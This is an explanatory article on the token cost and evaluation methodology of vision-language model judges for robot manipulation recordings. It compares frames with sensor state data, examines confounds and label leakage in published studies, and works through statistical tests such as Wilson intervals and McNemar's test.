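Testing a judge for conflicts, repeating a question in a different order and asking about each source separately all take extra calls to a model, and model makers charge for each call by the token. Tokens also fill the context window, the limit on how much a model can process at once. Two formulas give the size of a robot recording:

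image tokens = cameras × frames per camera × tokens per frame

state tokens = seconds × readings per second × values per reading × tokens per number

### The price of a frame and of a number

Services count images very differently. These are the rates for a 640 × 480 camera frame:

| Model and format | Rule | Tokens per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 and 4, frame of a video | Fixed rate | 70, or 280 at high resolution |
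| Gemini 3 and 4, separate image | Fixed rate | 1,120 by default, 280 to 2,240 by setting |
| GPT-6 Astra | Number of 32-pixel squares × 1.2 | 360 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Number of 28-pixel squares | 414 |

The Gemini rates come from Google's *Media resolution* as of 30 October 2026, the Astra rule from OpenAI as of 20 October, and the Claude rule from Anthropic's *Vision* as of 14 November. For Claude, the frame is 22.9 squares wide and 17.1 high, which round up to 23 × 18 = 414 squares.

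Google's documentation isn't fully consistent on video. *Understand and count tokens* gives 263 tokens per second, almost four times the rate in the table at one frame per second. It also shows how to read the token count returned with each reply, which is safer than relying on either published rate.

The number of tokens needed for a numerical value is less certain. Google estimates that a token is about four characters of text, so "0.16" with its comma and space would take one and a half tokens. But a model may split numbers into single digits, which would raise that to five or six. The examples below assume four tokens per value, including the separator.

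### Twelve seconds in four forms

Suppose two cameras record the 12-second mug attempt, and a judge receives one frame per second from each, or 24 frames. Eight readings taken ten times per second add 12 × 10 × 8 = 960 numbers, or 3,840 tokens at four tokens each. A sensor narrative with seven phases, at about 40 tokens per phase, adds about 280 tokens. In the last form, the judge receives the narrative and 14 keyframes, one per phase from each camera.

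| Input for 12 seconds | Gemini, video frames | Gemini, separate images | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames only | 1,680 | 26,880 | 8,640 | 9,936 |
| Frames and 960 numbers | 5,520 | 30,720 | 12,480 | 13,776 |
| Frames and narrative | 1,960 | 27,160 | 8,920 | 10,216 |
| Keyframes and narrative | 1,260 | 15,960 | 5,320 | 6,076 |

The instructions in the prompt usually add a few hundred tokens. At Anthropic's price of $4 per million input tokens for Opus 5.5, the four forms cost 4.0, 5.5, 4.1 and 2.4 cents. The narrative adds almost nothing to the cost, whereas the raw numbers add more than a third.

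Keyframes save tokens on Astra and Claude, but they can use more on Gemini. Fourteen keyframes sent as separate images at the default setting, plus the narrative, use eight times as many tokens as the whole clip sent as video with the same narrative. The 1,260 in the first column assumes software packs the keyframes into a short clip. Each separate image gets 16 times as many tokens as a video frame, though, so the model may detect more detail in it.

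### When numbers cost more than pictures

A two-minute recording has ten times as many frames and numbers. The narrative grows less if the software limits the number of phases. The table uses a limit of 39 phases, which Dong and colleagues set for ProTracer on recordings of up to two minutes.

| Input for two minutes | Gemini, video frames | Gemini, separate images | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
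|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames only | 16,800 | 268,800 | 86,400 | 99,360 |
| Frames and 9,600 numbers | 55,200 | 307,200 | 124,800 | 137,760 |
| Frames and narrative | 18,360 | 270,360 | 87,960 | 100,920 |
| Keyframes and narrative | 7,020 | 88,920 | 29,640 | 33,852 |

Anthropic accepts at most 100 images per request for models with a 200,000-token window, and this recording has 240. According to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, as of 30 November 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens for requests of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. The higher rate applies to the whole request, so 240 separate images cost $1.08 rather than $0.54.

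Raw numbers cost more than pictures once the sampling rate exceeds

(cameras × frames per second × tokens per frame) / (values × tokens per number)

With two cameras each supplying one frame per second and eight values in each state reading, the state data uses as many tokens as the images at 4.4 readings per second for Gemini's video frames, 22.5 for Astra, 25.9 for Claude and 70 for Gemini's separate images. These thresholds assume four tokens per value, and they double if each value takes two.

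Many robot recordings far exceed them. The roughly 5,000 numbers in the full record of the mug attempt take 20,000 tokens, twice as many as Claude's 24 frames. Force sensors often record even faster. Eight values at 500 Hz produce 48,000 numbers in 12 seconds, or 192,000 tokens, which would cost 77 cents on Opus 5.5. Two minutes would take 1.92 million tokens, too many for a million-token context window.

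### Pairs, repeats and answers

A preference judge compares two attempts, which doubles the input, and asking it five times multiplies the total by five. Labelling one pair of 12-second attempts this way, with both frames and numbers, takes 137,760 tokens on Claude and costs 55 cents.

Using separate image and state judges, as PRIMT does, adds few tokens, because each source still goes to a model once per round and only the instructions are sent twice. Asking about individual steps can add far more. *Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal* (ElMallah, Chhajer and Lee, 2025) proposes a judge that reports which subgoals a robot achieved, using either one prompt for the whole task or one per subgoal. If the mug task has four subgoals, using one prompt per subgoal and including all the frames in each would quadruple the image tokens. Sending only the frames around each subgoal would avoid this, but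 the software would then have to identify where each subgoal begins.

ElMallah and colleagues estimate the cost of an attempt as

C = α × T / 1000 + β × M

where T is the number of prompt tokens, M the number of images, and α and β their prices. The formula leaves out the model's answer, which can be the largest item. Google Cloud charges $4 per million input tokens for Gemini 4 Argon from 1 December 2026, but $20 per million output tokens, including the model's reasoning. The 24 video frames cost 0.7 cents, while 2,000 tokens of reasoning about them cost 4 cents.

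Discounts can offset much of the cost of repeated calls. Google Cloud halves Argon's prices for batch jobs, which suits judges that process recordings overnight. It also charges a twentieth of the input price for text and images stored from an earlier call. Such caching usually works only if the prompts begin identically, so reversing the order of two attempts requires a second stored copy. Five calls split between two orders would therefore cost as much as two full prompts and three cached ones. On Argon, with video frames and numbers, caching would cut the input cost per label from 22 cents to about 9.5.

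### What published systems cost

ProTracer costs about $0.09 and takes 40 to 60 seconds per attempt on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dong and colleagues attribute most of the time to its two model calls. A thousand attempts would cost about $90 and take 11 to 17 hours if run one after another.

The nine cents covers both input and output, and the model's prices allow a rough estimate of the split. In August 2026, Google listed this model at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Sending fourteen keyframes as separate images, with a narrative, would cost 3.2 cents. The remaining 5.8 cents would pay for about 4,800 output tokens of descriptions and reasoning. If this estimate is about right, halving the number of keyframes would cut the total cost by less than a fifth.

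For PRIMT, Wang and colleagues report the average cost of GPT-4o for training on each group of tasks:

| Method | Button, door, sweeping | Picking, stacking, peg | Standing, walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F (images) | $84.14 | $57.42 | $84.27 |
| RL-SaLLM-F (state text) | $83.22 | $55.31 | $89.69 |
| PRIMT (both) | $120.42 | $79.73 | $124.01 |

Training also took longer with PRIMT (6.8 to 7.6 hours) than with the other two (4.3 to 5.6 hours). Wang and colleagues estimate that 20,000 human labels per task, at 5 to 10 cents each, would cost $1,000 to $2,000, and conclude that PRIMT saves over 92 percent.

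That saving is probably overstated, because 20,000 is the maximum number of labels in PRIMT's settings and the model's $120.42 bill looks too small to cover that many. It would come to 0.6 cents per label. OpenAI counts at least 85 tokens per image for GPT-4o, so 30 keyframes for a pair of attempts take at least 2,550 tokens. Three rounds of questions would take at least 7,650, before any state text or answers. At 0.6 cents per label, that is less than 80 cents per million tokens, far below GPT-4o's list price. PRIMT most likely bought far fewer labels, in which case human labelling would also have cost less than the estimate.

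The assumed human wage also matters. Wang and colleagues gave a rate of 10,000 comparisons in 84 hours in their talk, so 5 to 10 cents per label is about $6 to $12 an hour. A person at that price would be much cheaper than the 55-cent label from Opus 5.5, so automatic labelling saves money only if the prompt is reasonably compact.

Wang and colleagues also tried the cheaper GPT-4o-mini on two tasks. They report that it cost 94 percent less and performed 16 to 26 percent worse, which they describe as a 13-fold gain in cost efficiency. This ratio favors very cheap models, so a judge that cost almost nothing could score just as well even if the robot rarely succeeded.

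The 94 percent saving is doubtful for images. OpenAI counts 2,833 tokens for a low-detail image on GPT-4o-mini, 33 times as many as on GPT-4o. If the 94 percent is only the difference in price per token, each image would cost twice as much on GPT-4o-mini. The paper doesn't break the saving down by type of input, so it may hold only for the state text.

The reading instructions from the exploratory-manipulation study use most of their tokens once per task rather than on every attempt. Ge and colleagues needed one to five rounds per task, each typically taking 5 to 30 minutes and 50,000 to 200,000 tokens of the coding agent's context. The total is at most about a million tokens, or $4 at Opus 5.5's input price, although an agent that rereads its context at every step may be billed for more. Spread over 1,000 attempts, a million tokens is 1,000 per attempt.

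The finished instruction adds at most 1,000 tokens to each later prompt, about a quarter as many as the 960 numbers take. The judge still receives the frames and readings, and Ge and colleagues say that the frames account for most of the cost of each call. A laboratory can avoid the call by turning the instruction into ordinary code.

### Input that fits but does harm

Longer input can also make a judge less accurate, even when it fits easily in the context window. In the mug attempt, the gripper takes about 0.2 seconds to open, so at ten readings per second, roughly three of the 960 numbers record the release. In a two-minute recording, it would be roughly three of 9,600. The narrative describes the release on a separate line.

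A longer context could matter because a model's attention is spread over more tokens. Suppose an attention head gives the decisive token 100 times as much weight as any other token. That token receives 100/1,100, or about 9 percent, of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, but only about 1 percent among 10,000. Real models can compensate because they have many heads, some of which can focus very sharply on a single token. This calculation shows how attention could be diluted, but it doesn't measure the effect on accuracy.

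FailTime allows a rough comparison between short and long recordings. With the file of raw readings, Robotics-ER 1.6 timed 33.50 percent of failures in the short recordings to within half a second, up from 14.29 percent without it. On the long recordings, the gain was less than 3 points. With a one-second limit, the readings raised its score from 36.21 to 44.83 percent on the short recordings but lowered it from 34.21 to 30.70 percent on the long ones. That drop is about two of 57 failures, so it could be chance. Gemini lost much less of the benefit on the long recordings.

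The long recordings also had different robots and scenes, so length may not be the cause. A cleaner test would add idle time to short recordings and change nothing else, but Dong and colleagues don't report one.

Experiments that removed part of the input give more direct evidence. Cropping frames in FailBench, selecting frames in Gupta and colleagues' work, and pruning image tokens in LLaVA all improved results, as long as the most informative parts remained. But Chen's judge did much worse with only the last image. A judge can therefore receive too many frames or too few, and the right number depends on how well the software chooses them.

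### More frames or more readings?

A laboratory can show a judge when the gripper opened by raising the frame rate or adding sensor data. Timing the release to a tenth of a second requires ten frames per second from one camera. Over 12 seconds, those frames take 8,400 tokens as Gemini video frames, 43,200 on Astra or 49,680 on Claude. Sensor readings of the gripper's opening at the same rate are 120 numbers, or 480 tokens. The frames therefore take about 18 times as many tokens as the sensor data on Gemini and about 100 times as many on Claude.

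The comparison reverses for questions about the result. A single frame at the end may settle whether the mug is upright, for example. For a judge that has to answer both questions, the token-efficient choice is a few well-timed frames and a dense record of one or two sensor values. A higher frame rate is worth the extra tokens when the brief event involves something without a sensor, such as a cup tipping over after the hand has let go.

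### What each shortcut discards

State data can be shortened in several ways. The token counts below are for the same 12 seconds:

| Method | Tokens | What the judge loses |
|---|---|---|
| All eight values, 10 readings per second | 3,840 | Anything faster than a tenth of a second |
| All eight values, 2 readings per second | 768 | Brief events, such as the 0.2-second release |
| Gripper opening only, 10 readings per second | 480 | The hand's position and rotation |
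| Seven-phase narrative | 280 | The path and speed within each phase, and movements below the thresholds |
| Plot of 512 × 512 pixels | 308 on Astra, 361 on Claude, 1,120 on Gemini | Exact values |

A plot uses the same number of tokens however many readings it shows. Plotting the 960 numbers would save between 71 and 92 percent of the tokens, and plotting the 48,000 numbers from a 500 Hz recording would save more than 99 percent. However, a plot 512 pixels wide has room for only about 40 readings per second across 12 seconds, so very brief spikes can merge or vanish. These savings are calculated from token counts, not measured on a working judge.

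Shrinking the plot to save more tokens can worsen results, since sharp plots did clearly better than blurry ones in the heart-recording test by Gwiazda and colleagues. Google recommends a higher resolution for reading charts. OpenAI warns that its models may struggle with graphs with varying colours or line styles, so separate panels for the gripper and the hand are probably safer than several lines on one set of axes.

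Shrinking or cropping camera frames can reduce the number of tokens they use. On Claude, a full-HD frame of 1920 × 1080 pixels uses 2,691 tokens, 6.5 times as many as one at 640 × 480, but shrinking it loses fine detail across the whole image. Cropping a 640 × 480 frame to a quarter of its area reduces its tokens from 414 to 108 and keeps the detail inside the rectangle. FailBench's method needs an extra call with four frames to choose the rectangle, and a badly chosen rectangle removes the evidence completely. Neither shrinking nor cropping saves tokens on Gemini, because its rates are fixed.

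Software can also combine a short summary with detailed readings from a few moments. For the mug, it could send the seven-phase narrative plus the gripper's opening width at 100 readings per second, for half a second around when the gripper closes and half a second around when it opens. That adds 100 numbers, or 400 tokens, compared with 4,800 tokens for the gripper's full record at that rate. However, the software chooses these moments using the same thresholds it uses to write the summary. If the mug slips 2 millimetres and the software ignores changes that small, the judge receives neither a sentence about the slip nor the readings that would reveal it.

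## How can one tell whether the added data caused the improvement?

Suppose a laboratory adds state data to a judge's camera frames, and accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent. The state data may have made the judge better at assessing the robot's behaviour, but there are other possible explanations. The data may contain the quantity that defines success, or the annotators may have used the same sensors to write the labels. The judge may also have received a better prompt at the same time. With a few dozen recordings, the rise could be due to chance.

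### When the state data contains the answer

PRIMT's button, door and sweeping tasks come from *Meta-World* (2019), a set of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm. In most of them, an attempt succeeds if

‖o − g‖ < ε

Here o is the object's position, g is the goal position, and ε is a distance limit. The limit is 3 centimetres for opening a drawer, 5 for pushing an object and 8 for opening a door. The simulator describes each time step with 39 numbers, including the object's position and, unless the experimenter hides it, the goal position.

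Suppose the last row of state data puts a pushed block at (0.10, 0.70, 0.02) metres and the goal at (0.12, 0.73, 0.02). The distance between them is √(0.02² + 0.03²) = 0.036 metres, which is within the simulator's limit for success. A judge that calculates this distance reproduces the simulator's label exactly, while an image judge has to estimate the distance from pixels. The limit also creates failures that few viewers would recognise. If a drawer stops 4 centimetres short of its target, the simulator records a failure, and an image judge that calls the drawer open is marked wrong.

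The success rule also varies between papers. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) follows the original Meta-World rule, which requires the object to come within the limit only once. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if the object is within the limit at the last step, so a block that slides across the goal and off the table fails, though it would pass under the original rule. For sweeping, *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (2026) applies the 5-centimetre limit only to horizontal distance and adds a separate 2-centimetre limit for height. A judge that isn't told which rule applies can lose points even when it describes the attempt correctly.

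PRIMT's state judge reads object coordinates, and Wang and colleagues measured label accuracy against the simulator's reward. Meta-World calculates that reward largely from the distances between hand, object and goal, so the state judge receives much of the information that determines the correct labels. It may still fail to use that information. In the button test by Tu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini received the object and target positions but agreed with the simulator only 58.2 percent of the time. Even if exact positions help in simulation, the gain may disappear on a real robot. A fairer test would give the judge positions estimated from camera images, or only the robot's joint and gripper readings.

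### What the annotators saw

FailTime's annotators worked with the robot's readings alongside the video. For the mug, an annotator could read the release at 8.60 seconds directly off the gripper data. A judge given the same data can find the same jump, while a judge given only images has to match a time that may have come from a sensor. The label is probably right, since the gripper did open then, but the score partly measures whether the judge and the annotator used the same kind of data.

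Dong and colleagues report that 99.6 percent of the annotators' disagreements about onset were within half a second. Seeing the same sensor data would make it easier for annotators to agree, although the written onset rule for each failure type must have helped too. A second group could label the same failures from video alone. If sensor data improved the judge's timing against both sets of labels, the gain couldn't come only from the judge having the same sensor data as the first annotators. The video-only labels would have their own bias, towards the moment when a failure becomes visible.

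How researchers choose recordings can also reveal the answer. For *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) collected human preferences between two driving routes, one that a human driver took and an alternative. They selected the pairs using rule-based scores for lane keeping and progress, and the judge receives such scores together with images.

In 503 of the 1,166 test pairs, the human driver's route has the lower progress score, and the annotator preferred it 304 times. In the other 663 pairs, the annotator preferred the human driver's route 608 times. Always choosing that route would therefore match 912 labels (78 percent), compared with 76 percent for the trained judge. The judge isn't told which route the human drove, but the scores contain clues because of the rule used to select the pairs. These clues might not exist in randomly chosen pairs.

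### Several changes at once

New methods often change the input and the model together. Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with RL-VLM-F on 500 pairs of attempts per dataset. Their version of RL-VLM-F prompts GPT-5 mini with only the final frame of each attempt, while Robometer is a trained model that compares whole videos. A difference in their scores could come from the extra frames, the training or both.

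ProTracer differs from plain Gemini in its frames, prompts, number of model calls and access to sensor data. A version of ProTracer without sensor data helps to separate the effect of that data from the effect of the other changes. On the short attempts, ProTracer gained 43 points over Gemini with video at identifying when a failure happened, but only 3 of those points came without sensor data. At identifying the type of failure, it gained 23 points, 8 of which came without sensor data.

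Output limits can differ too. In the exploratory-manipulation study, Ge and colleagues let HY-Embodied-0.5-X write up to 2,048 tokens when it received only motion data, but up to 4,096 when it received video. The extra room to reason may explain part of any difference in results between those conditions.

### How much can 21 recordings show?

A score from a small test is only a rough estimate of how a judge would do on many more recordings. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the score. For small samples, Wilson's formula works well:

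(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of correct answers, n is the number of recordings, and z is 1.96. These are the intervals for some of the results in the exploratory-manipulation study and for FailTime's long attempts:

| Judge and test | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, safe, motion data | 12 of 21 (57%) | 37–76% |
| GPT-5.5, lamp, motion data | 13 of 21 (62%) | 41–79% |
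| GPT-5.5, safe, with reading instruction | 21 of 21 (100%) | 85–100% |
| Gemini, onset, video only | 5 of 57 (9%) | 4–19% |
| Gemini, onset, video and raw readings | 14 of 57 (25%) | 15–37% |
| ProTracer, onset | 23 of 57 (40%) | 29–53% |

The difference between 12 and 13 correct answers is too small to be evidence of an effect. The safe has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33 percent. That is just below the confidence interval for 12 of 21, so GPT-5.5 probably did better than guessing, but perhaps only slightly. The effect of the reading instruction is large enough to be clear even with only 21 recordings.

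Robotics-ER 1.6's onset score of 14.91 percent on the long attempts corresponds to 8.5 of 57 failures, so it is probably an average of two runs. Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of the model's random variation but doesn't enlarge the test, which still contains only 57 failures.

### Two judges on the same recordings

The intervals for ProTracer and for Gemini with raw readings overlap, but the difference between the two judges may still be real. Both received the same 57 failures, some probably easy for both and others hard for both. McNemar's test excludes these by counting only the failures that exactly one judge timed correctly.

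Dong and colleagues report the totals, 23 and 14, but not how the correct answers overlap. Here is one invented overlap that fits the totals:

| | Gemini right | Gemini wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProTracer right | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| ProTracer wrong | 3 | 31 | 34 |
| Total | 14 | 43 | 57 |

The judges differ on 15 failures, and ProTracer is right on 12 of them. If neither judge were better, each of the 15 would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, is

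p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 0.035

The four numbers in brackets are the number of ways Gemini could win 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the 15 tosses. By the usual 5 percent standard, this would count as evidence that ProTracer is better.

Other overlaps fit the same totals but give different p-values, such as 0.004 for a split of 9 to 0 and 0.09 for a split of 16 to 7. Readers therefore can't run the test from the published scores. They would need each judge's answer for each recording, which researchers could release in little more than a spreadsheet.

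### Recordings that resemble each other

The intervals and the paired test assume that the recordings are independent. In the exploratory-manipulation study, the simulator had only ten versions of each object, so 21 recordings must repeat some versions, and each real-robot task used a single setup. A judge that misreads one safe will probably misread the same safe again, so the true uncertainty is likely to be larger than the table shows.

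Building many pairs from a few recordings makes this problem worse. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) tests a judge of AI-generated robot videos on 50 videos that people had scored. Those videos make 1,225 pairs, and the judge ordered 87.6 percent of them correctly. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. But each video appears in 49 pairs, so misjudging one video badly can cause the judge to order dozens of pairs wrongly.

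A cluster bootstrap can account for such groups. For the safes, software would draw safes at random, keeping all the recordings of each safe together and allowing the same safe to be drawn more than once. It would then recalculate the difference between the two judges and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results forms the interval.

*RoboJudge* (2026) uses a paired version of this method to compare judges of generated robot videos. On one metric, its judge correlated more strongly with human ratings than GPT-5.5 did. The interval for the difference in correlation was 0.010 to 0.078, so the improvement is probably real but could be too small to matter.

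### Accuracy about events or agreement with people?

Most of the experiments on added state data score a judge on success, failure onset or a simulator's reward. Human preference is a different target, because someone who watched only video can't have reacted to a force reading that the video doesn't show.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 pairs of attempts at placing the mug. In 10 of them, the robot squeezes the mug hard enough during the better-looking attempt to crack the glaze where the camera can't see it. An image judge that agrees with video-only raters on all 100 pairs identifies the less damaging attempt in only 90. A judge that also uses the force readings could identify it in all 100, but would then agree with the raters on only 90. Whether the force data improves the judge's score therefore depends on whether the lab measures agreement with the raters or correct identification of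 the less damaging attempt.

The right target depends on the verdict's purpose. If the reward is meant to protect the mug, the laboratory should care about the force, but if it is meant to make the robot's movements look calm to people nearby, preferences based on video alone may be the right target.

In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had three people choose the better video in each of 200 pairs. Eight VLMs judged the same kind of video and, on average, matched the majority's choice in 91.9 percent of pairs from a simulation modelled on a real robot and 82.9 percent of pairs from LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks. Video is evidently enough to predict many of the preferences that people form from video.

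The R2S-Eval judges received no joint data, although the team had recorded the real robot's joint angles 60 times per second and could have taken similar readings from the simulator. So the study can't show whether adding this data would raise or lower the judges' agreement with the raters.

PRIMT comes closer to answering this question by comparing an image judge and a state judge with human experts on 200 pairs of button-pressing attempts. However, it has no judge that combines images and state data, and the paper doesn't specify whether the experts saw video, numbers or both. *DriveCritic* has human preferences and a judge with mixed inputs, but it concerns driving, and one of its authors labelled the whole test set. That author also discarded pairs that were too ambiguous, for which extra data may matter most.

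No published study of robot manipulation appears to have collected human preferences under known viewing conditions and then scored image-only, state-only and combined judges on the same pairs. Such a study would need two groups of raters, one that sees only the video and one that also sees the state data with a short explanation. Scoring every judge against both groups would show whether state data helps predict what people prefer from the video alone, what they prefer when they also see the state data, or neither. The study should also report how often raters in the same group agree, because even a good judge can't consistently match people who disagree with each other.

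### A controlled comparison

A sound experiment would use the same model, instruction, number of calls and output limit throughout, and change only the input:

| Condition | Input | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Camera frames | The starting point |
| More images | Extra frames, up to the combined condition's token count | Whether more visual input would help as much |
| State | State data only | Whether the readings are enough without pictures |
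| Combined | Frames and the matching state data | The full judge |
| Shuffled | Frames and state data from another attempt at the same task | Whether the content of the readings matters |
| Simple classifier | State data, with no language model | Whether a short rule can find the answer |

The extra frames matter because state data uses tokens that could go to video instead. The 960 numbers in the 12-second example take about 3,840 tokens, enough for 54 more Gemini video frames. Those frames would raise the rate of both cameras from one frame per second to more than three, and a judge could then time a release much better.

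Two invented sets of results show how the conditions work together:

| Condition | Laboratory A, accuracy (%) | Laboratory B, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 70 | 70 |
| More images | 72 | 79 |
| Combined | 80 | 80 |
| Shuffled | 66 | 79 |

In laboratory A, the content of the readings helped the judge. The best estimate of the benefit is 8 points, the gap between "combined" and "more images". The 14-point gap between "combined" and "shuffled" overstates the benefit because the wrong readings also misled the judge. In laboratory B, the judge did almost as well with readings from another attempt, so the gain probably came from the longer prompt or from a hint about what to look for.

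Comparison with the simple classifier helps avoid giving the language model too much credit. Simple programs matched the VLM on the simulated tasks in the exploratory-manipulation study, and in Meta-World a distance threshold would match the success labels perfectly by definition. The classifier should be tested on objects it wasn't trained on, because it may have memorised the ones it was.

Before running any judge, people should also sort the recordings by whether visible motion or contact decides the outcome. A toppled mug goes in the motion group, and a connector that may not be fully seated goes in the contact group. If the readings supply contact information that the frames lack, most of the gain should appear in the contact group. A similar gain in both groups would suggest that the added text mainly directs the judge's attention, as cropping the frames did in FailBench.

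Each group must be large enough for the paired test. Suppose state data corrects 10 percent of the image judge's verdicts and makes another 5 percent wrong, for a net gain of 5 points. A laboratory would need roughly 470 independent recordings in the group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this gain at the 5 percent significance level. FailTime's long set has 100 recordings in total, and the exploratory-manipulation study has 15 or 21 per task.
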